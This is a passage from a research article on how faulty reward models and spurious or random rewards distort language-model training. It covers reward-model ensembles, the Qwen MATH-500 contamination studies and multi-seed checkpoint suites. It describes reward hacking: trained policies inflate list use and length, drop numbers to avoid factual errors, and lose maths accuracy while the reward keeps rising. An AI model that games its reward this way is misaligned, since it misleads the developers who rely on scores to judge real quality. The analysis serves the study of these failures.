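where r is the reward, β determines how strongly the reward counts against staying close to the original model, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that 8% of a model's answers are lists and that the reward model gives lists an undeserved bonus of 0.5. That is a mild error, since it would prefer a list to an equally good answer without one only 62% of the time. Training multiplies the odds of a list by e^(0.5β):

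| β | Share of answers that are lists |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 8% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 51% |
| 10 | 93% |

These numbers are invented, but Eisenstein and colleagues observed something similar. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in their preference data were lists, so people showed no obvious preference for lists. After reinforcement learning with several of the reward models, roughly 50% of answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for overall quality, but when it was for factual accuracy they became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid getting any wrong.

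Best-of-N selection has the same problem in a milder form. If a reward model's errors vary with a standard deviation of s and extreme errors are no more common than in a bell curve, the average error in the winning answer's score is at most

s × √(2 ln N)

apart from any error common to all answers to the prompt. The limit is 2.1s for 10 answers and 3.7s for 1,000. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive this bound for the average of several reward models as well as for one. A larger search can still find better answers, but it also gives errors more chances to win.

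A faulty reward model is easy to replace in one sense, because a new one can score the same text and few databases depend on the old scores. But replacing it doesn't change the language models that developers have already trained with the faulty one.

### Would a set of reward models reveal the errors?

Physicists publish many replicas of a proton fit so that users can see how much uncertainty the data leave. Eisenstein and colleagues tried something similar with reward models. They trained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch, changing only the seed, and then turned each copy into five reward models, each with a different seed, for a total of 25 per task and model size.

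The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when choosing the best of 16 new answers, two models from different pretraining runs picked different winners more than half the time. A single accuracy score would have hidden these differences.

Combining five reward models also improved the results. The table shows how often the selected summary beat one from the original model, for the largest of the three sizes.

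| Reward used to select summaries | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Average of five with the same pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Average of five with different pretraining runs | 90% |

The judge in this table was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' mistakes. In the reinforcement learning tests, a separate language model detected more cases where further training made the answers worse.

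Varying the pretraining seed helped more than varying only the fine-tuning seed, but neither removed the errors that the reward models shared. The combined reward model still led to lists in about half of all answers, because its members all gave lists high scores. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained T5 models, five at each size, so that others could build combined models without doing the pretraining themselves.

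Agreement among reward models is weak evidence that their scores are correct. Suppose three models all give an answer 8 points on a common scale. Its true quality may be 8, or it may be 5 with all three models scoring it 3 points too high. Afrin and Shihab later proved that no calculation on the scores alone can distinguish these cases. But disagreement can be harmless, since scores of 4, 8 and 12 average to the correct score if the true quality is 8.

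There is also a theoretical case for averaging. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a reward model is close enough to the true reward, gains measured with it carry over to the true reward, and uses this to derive how quickly an ensemble improves. But an average can't come close to the true reward if all its members have the same error. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) gives a formula for this limit, under which four independent evaluators, each right 84% of the time, would together be right about 98% of the time. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the four would be right only 90% of the time, and adding more evaluators could never raise that above 92%.

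Real reward models seem to be at least that closely related. Afrin and Shihab estimated that four of them were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. In another test, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. Picking the answer with the highest average score from five reward models gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, about 3 percentage points more than using a single model. A perfect judge would have reached 37%. Averaging reduced the overstatement of scores more clearly than it improved the answers, and no more sophisticated way of combining scores clearly beat the plain average. The language model was very weak, so the effects may differ in size for better ones.

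Using models from different companies doesn't solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used the average judgement of four language models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families as the reward. Accuracy on maths problems rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. One judge was the model being trained, which made the panel less independent, but the other three stayed fixed and didn't prevent the decline.

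A released set of reward models is therefore useful for finding answers on which the models disagree, and its makers should vary the base model and preference data as well as the seed. Finding errors the models share requires comparing their scores with evidence from outside the set, such as human judgements or maths problems with known answers. This can take a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab devised a guarantee based on two independent outside measures of quality, but with 80 pairs of answers it was too loose to be informative. They estimate that a useful guarantee would have needed about 100,000 pairs.

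## Which lessons apply to released model checkpoints?

Researchers use released checkpoints in two ways, and each has its own precedent. Some train a checkpoint further, and it keeps tendencies from its earlier training, as ImageNet weights did. These tendencies can make a new training method look better than it is. The best-known example is Qwen2.5-Math, a family of open maths models from Alibaba, which improved a great deal in 2025 experiments even when researchers rewarded its answers at random. Other researchers study a checkpoint to learn how models develop, but their findings may describe only a single training run. Geneticists have the same problem with a reference genome that comes mostly from one donor.

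### Training on checked answers

In maths and programming, a simple program can often check whether an answer is right, so developers can train a language model without a reward model. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). A common version, GRPO, works like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, for example 16.
2. A program gives each answer a reward r, which is 1 if the final result matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't.
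3. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage, A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation.
4. It makes the words in answers with a positive advantage more likely, and the words in the others less likely.

If four of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

Most research groups start from the same family of models. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in such rewards. Of the 46 that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. The choice is understandable, since the weights are free to download and the models are good at maths, but a peculiarity of Qwen could affect nearly the whole literature.

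### What random rewards did

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, with five different rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. The model scored 49.4% before training.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The original model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
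| Incorrect | A particular wrong answer that the model often gives | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the box that the instructions ask for | 13.8 |

Random rewards achieved almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, although they contain no information about maths. But with the same rewards, models from the Llama family and from OLMo2, Ai2's open series, gained little or got worse.

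Shao and colleagues also tried two published methods that use very little outside information. One trains the model on the majority vote among its own answers, and the other trains it on a single solved problem. Both produced strong gains on Qwen models but often none on the other families. Anyone who tested these methods only on Qwen could reasonably have concluded that they worked in general.

Whether RLVR works with a faulty checker also depends on which checkpoint a researcher starts from. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on MATH-500 when the checker gave the opposite reward on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B's training collapsed when it did so on 30%.

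Part of the gain may come from a low starting score. Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a blog post about the paper, reports criticism that the untrained model should have scored about 64.3%. If so, random rewards added only 6.5 points and correct ones 14.2. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to several papers on similar grounds, arguing that a trained model should at least beat the original with a few worked examples in its prompt.

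The model's score is easy to change without any training. The follow-up post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a prompt unrelated to maths raised it by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. In *Reasoning or Memorization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the model also did much better without its official chat format, and that training mostly brought it up to that level. Accounting for the low baseline makes the effect of training smaller, but it doesn't explain why a random reward would raise the score from that baseline.

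### A habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the latter, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

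The proposed cause is *clipping*, which stops the GRPO algorithm from pushing a word's probability further in one direction once it has moved by more than a set proportion, here 20%, in one round. Random rewards push up and down equally often, so without clipping they should cancel out on average. Wu and colleagues give the example of a word that already has a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can block only the downward pushes. Over many rounds, words that were already very likely become even more likely, and so do habits such as writing code.

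There is decent evidence that code helps this particular model. When Shao and colleagues made it begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, and even lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B, the maths model's general-purpose relative, from 41.6% to 22.2%.

More frequent use of code can't fully explain the gain. If the trained model had used code in 95.6% of its answers but kept its old accuracy on answers with and without code, it would have scored about 59.5%, a gain of only 10 points. The team also tried rewarding only answers without code. This removed the gain from the format reward, but the incorrect reward still worked as well as before on MATH-500.

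### Test questions in the training data

Wu and colleagues suspected that the Qwen model had been trained on the MATH-500 test problems, so they gave it the first 60% of each problem and had it generate the rest. It reproduced the remaining text exactly in 54.60% of cases, compared with 3.80% for Llama3.1-8B, and it answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems from May 2025, neither model reproduced the missing text of any problem. The difference is hard to explain unless the MATH-500 questions were in Qwen's training data.

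That does not show whether memorization caused the gains from random rewards. Wu and colleagues tested this on long, randomly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with five and ten steps. Random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

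This is good evidence that random rewards don't always help Qwen, but the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in kind. They are pure calculation, often with long decimal answers, and the team had to replace the usual reward of 1 or 0 with a graded reward for close answers. A habit that helps with word problems might be useless there. Shao and colleagues' own results on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, are therefore useful. The weak and random rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, which fits the idea that much of the larger gain came from familiar questions.

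Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memory inside a checkpoint that Shao's team had trained on spurious rewards. During training, the answers to MATH-500 problems became more predictable to the model while the full text became less predictable. Llama and OLMo did not show this pattern. Yan and colleagues traced answer retrieval to layers 18 to 20, and could raise or lower the model's score on the suspect problems by adjusting particular neurons.

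The analysis is partly circular. It classifies a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but the model could also have improved on those questions by getting better at using code. The split in predictability is stronger evidence, because it is hard to see why better reasoning would make ordinary text less predictable.

### A stronger starting model

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of words in their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and they calculated that this was too little to guide learning. The model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Shao and colleagues had reported roughly the opposite. But their own runs without clipping also rose or fell by chance from one seed to another, so a handful of runs probably can't settle the disagreement.

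Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already good at the task. Suppose that n of a group's G answers are correct. Correct rewards would push the model towards those answers, and tossing a coin instead reduces that push by an average of

n(G − n) / G.

For a group of 16 answers, this loss is 4 when 8 are right, 3 when 12 are right and 1.75 when 14 are right. Random rewards should therefore disturb a strong model less than a middling one, which fits strong models' smoother training curves. According to the paper, less of a strong model's loss comes from rewarding wrong answers.

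In this formula, however, the loss always equals the entire push that correct rewards would have given, so the average push towards correct answers is zero for both strong and weak models. The loss is also the same for two correct answers as for 14. The formula helps explain why a strong model might come to little harm, but not why it improves.

The experiments are more persuasive. A Llama model trained on answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, although its training later broke down without clipping. The effect is therefore not unique to Qwen, and the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't make similar gains. But Chen and colleagues say that the Llama model's base model and DeepSeek-R1 both show signs of exposure to MATH-500, so this isn't a clean test of the memory explanation.

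### The same answers and rewards for two checkpoints

A better test has to separate the quality of the answers from the model that learns from them. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with two checkpoints from the same OLMo-2 training run. One is from the end of general pre-training, after 3,896 billion tokens, and the other is from 5 billion tokens later, early in a second stage that used better and more task-focused text. Each checkpoint generated a set of answers to new arithmetic problems, and the team assigned those answers random rewards. They then trained both checkpoints on each set, keeping the rewards the same, with 16 runs for each combination of checkpoint and answer set.

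| Source of the answers | Checkpoint in training | Starting score | Average gain in points | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from training on either set. Both checkpoints were trained on the same examples, so the number of right answers that happened to earn a reward can't explain the difference. Something about the later checkpoint made it more responsive to training.

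With the earlier checkpoint's answers, most of the later checkpoint's average gain comes from one run. That run reached 80.0% and contributed 66.5 of the roughly 72 points gained over 16 runs, while the other 15 gained about 0.4 points each on average. The comparison in the last two rows is much more reliable, because the later checkpoint still gains almost 12 points on average when the best run is left out.

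Mao and colleagues also trained a somewhat later OLMo-2 checkpoint on meaningless strings of tokens instead of problems. When the usual maths instructions surrounded the strings, random rewards raised the model's score on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instructions, the score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Neither version contained a problem to solve, so the model can't have learned arithmetic from this training. It may have learned to use what it already knew, or to produce its answers more reliably.

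These results are evidence against memory as a complete explanation, because the test problems were new. The second stage may still have contained a lot of similar arithmetic, and the results provide little evidence of how much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500 came from memory. They also suggest why different teams get different results from the same model family, since the average effect of random rewards across 12 second-stage checkpoints ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. The average gain exceeded 10 points at only three of them.

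In their October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi still call the question open, since the studies differ in prompts, clipping settings and models. The explanations are also compatible. A model could have memorised some questions, have a useful habit of writing code and be strong enough to tolerate noisy training. Under each explanation, what the checkpoint learned earlier has a large effect on the result, so researchers can act before the dispute is settled. Gupta and Joshi recommend testing more than one model family, using questions newer than the model and including a run with random rewards for comparison. The random-reward run is an easy way to find out how much a new reward adds.

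### Suites for studying how models learn

Alibaba hasn't published Qwen's training text, so outsiders can't look up whether it included MATH-500. Wu and colleagues had to infer this from how the model completed half-finished questions. Some research groups avoid this problem by releasing the full record of a model's training, including the data.

The best-known example is *Pythia* (2023), by Stella Biderman, Hailey Schoelkopf and colleagues. The team trained language models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of two versions of the same public text collection, and released 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 models. All models trained on the same version received the same text in the same order, and anyone can reconstruct that order.

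Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of the run, or about 2.1 billion tokens. If a model can reproduce a passage at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, a researcher can list the text it was trained on in between. The Pythia team used this to test whether models are more likely to memorise text from late in training, and found that the order made little difference. The team also resumed training from a checkpoint near the end of the run, with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones in the remaining text. Because the original and retrained models share all their training up to that checkpoint, comparing them shows the effect of the changed pronouns.

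Training every model on text in the same order makes it easy to compare sizes, but an accident of that order could affect all of them. If an ability appears at step 20,000 in several sizes, the cause may be a batch of text they were all trained on just before, in which case the agreement between sizes would be weaker evidence than it looks.

### One training run is a sample of one

Geneticists had to sequence other people to learn which of the main reference donor's variants were unusual. Similarly, researchers who study a checkpoint have to train more copies with new seeds to learn which of its properties are unusual. In *MultiBERTs* (2021), Thibault Sellam, Steve Yadlowsky and colleagues distinguish a claim about one set of weights from a claim about the procedure that produced it. They trained 25 copies of BERT, a language model that Google had released in 2018, with different initial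 weights and different orders of the training text. They also published a statistical method that accounts for variation between runs as well as between test questions. More test questions can make a measurement of one copy very precise, but researchers have to test other copies to find out how much the result varies between them.

Simple arithmetic shows how much the extra runs are worth. Suppose that a finding holds in every one of n independent runs. At the usual 95% confidence level, the lowest plausible share p of all possible runs in which it holds is given by

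pⁿ = 0.05.

For a single run, p is 5%, so the finding could be a rare accident. For 10 runs, p is 74%, and for 25 runs it is 89%.

*PolyPythias* (2025), by Oskar van der Wal, Pietro Lesci and colleagues, extended Pythia with nine new training seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and released about 7,000 new checkpoints. Models of the same size generally went through the same phases of learning at similar times, whatever the seed. But a few runs were outliers, and a researcher with only one run per size could have mistaken an outlier for a normal run.

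How much the seed matters depends on what researchers measure. Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen fine-tuned BERT 100 times from the same checkpoint to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The team also tested the models on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

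### What current suites publish

The newer fully open releases are much larger and come with more material, but they rarely include extra seeds.

| Suite | Parameters | Full training runs per size | Released with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs (2021) | 110 million | 25 | Some intermediate checkpoints, statistical code |
| Pythia (2023) | 70 million to 12 billion | One for each version of the text | 154 checkpoints per model, text, exact order, code |
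| PolyPythias (2025) | 14 to 410 million | 10, including the original | About 7,000 new checkpoints |
| Apertus (2025) | 8 and 70 billion | One | Checkpoints, training code, scripts to prepare the text |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 7 and 32 billion | One | Text, code and checkpoints from every stage |

Apertus comes from a group of Swiss universities and Olmo 3 from Ai2. Olmicro, also from Ai2, returns to small models. Its smallest model has fewer parameters than the largest models in PolyPythias, so an outside group with the published code might have enough compute to train it with a few more seeds.

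The computation required is a serious objection to training large models with extra seeds. The Pythia team reported 2,540 hours on A100 graphics processors for its 410-million-parameter model and 72,300 hours for its 12-billion-parameter model. Training the largest model with nine more seeds would have taken about 650,000 hours, nearly five times as many as training all eight sizes once. Current models require far more computation. A training run's computation is roughly proportional to parameters times training tokens, so pre-training OLMo-2 7B took about seven and a half times as much as pre-training Pythia 12B.

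Training ten copies of a 32-billion-parameter model is too expensive to expect, but there are cheaper checks. A team can repeat the last tenth of a run, with the text in a new order, for about a tenth of the cost. The copies share the first nine-tenths of their training, so they aren't fully independent, but they show whether a finding depends on how training happened to end. A team can also look for the same effect in Olmo 3 and Apertus. An effect that appears in both is unlikely to be an accident of one seed. If it appears in only one, the cause could be the text, the architecture or chance, and this comparison isn't enough to identify which.

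Researchers can also use suites of small models to check whether the seed affects a particular measurement before applying that measurement to a large model. The result may not carry over from 410 million parameters to 32 billion, since the variation between runs may change with model size.

The cost objection is much weaker for research that starts from a finished checkpoint, because further training takes a tiny fraction of the computation of pre-training. Mao and colleagues could do 16 runs for each combination. With fewer, they might have missed the run that reached 80%, or had no other runs to compare it with.
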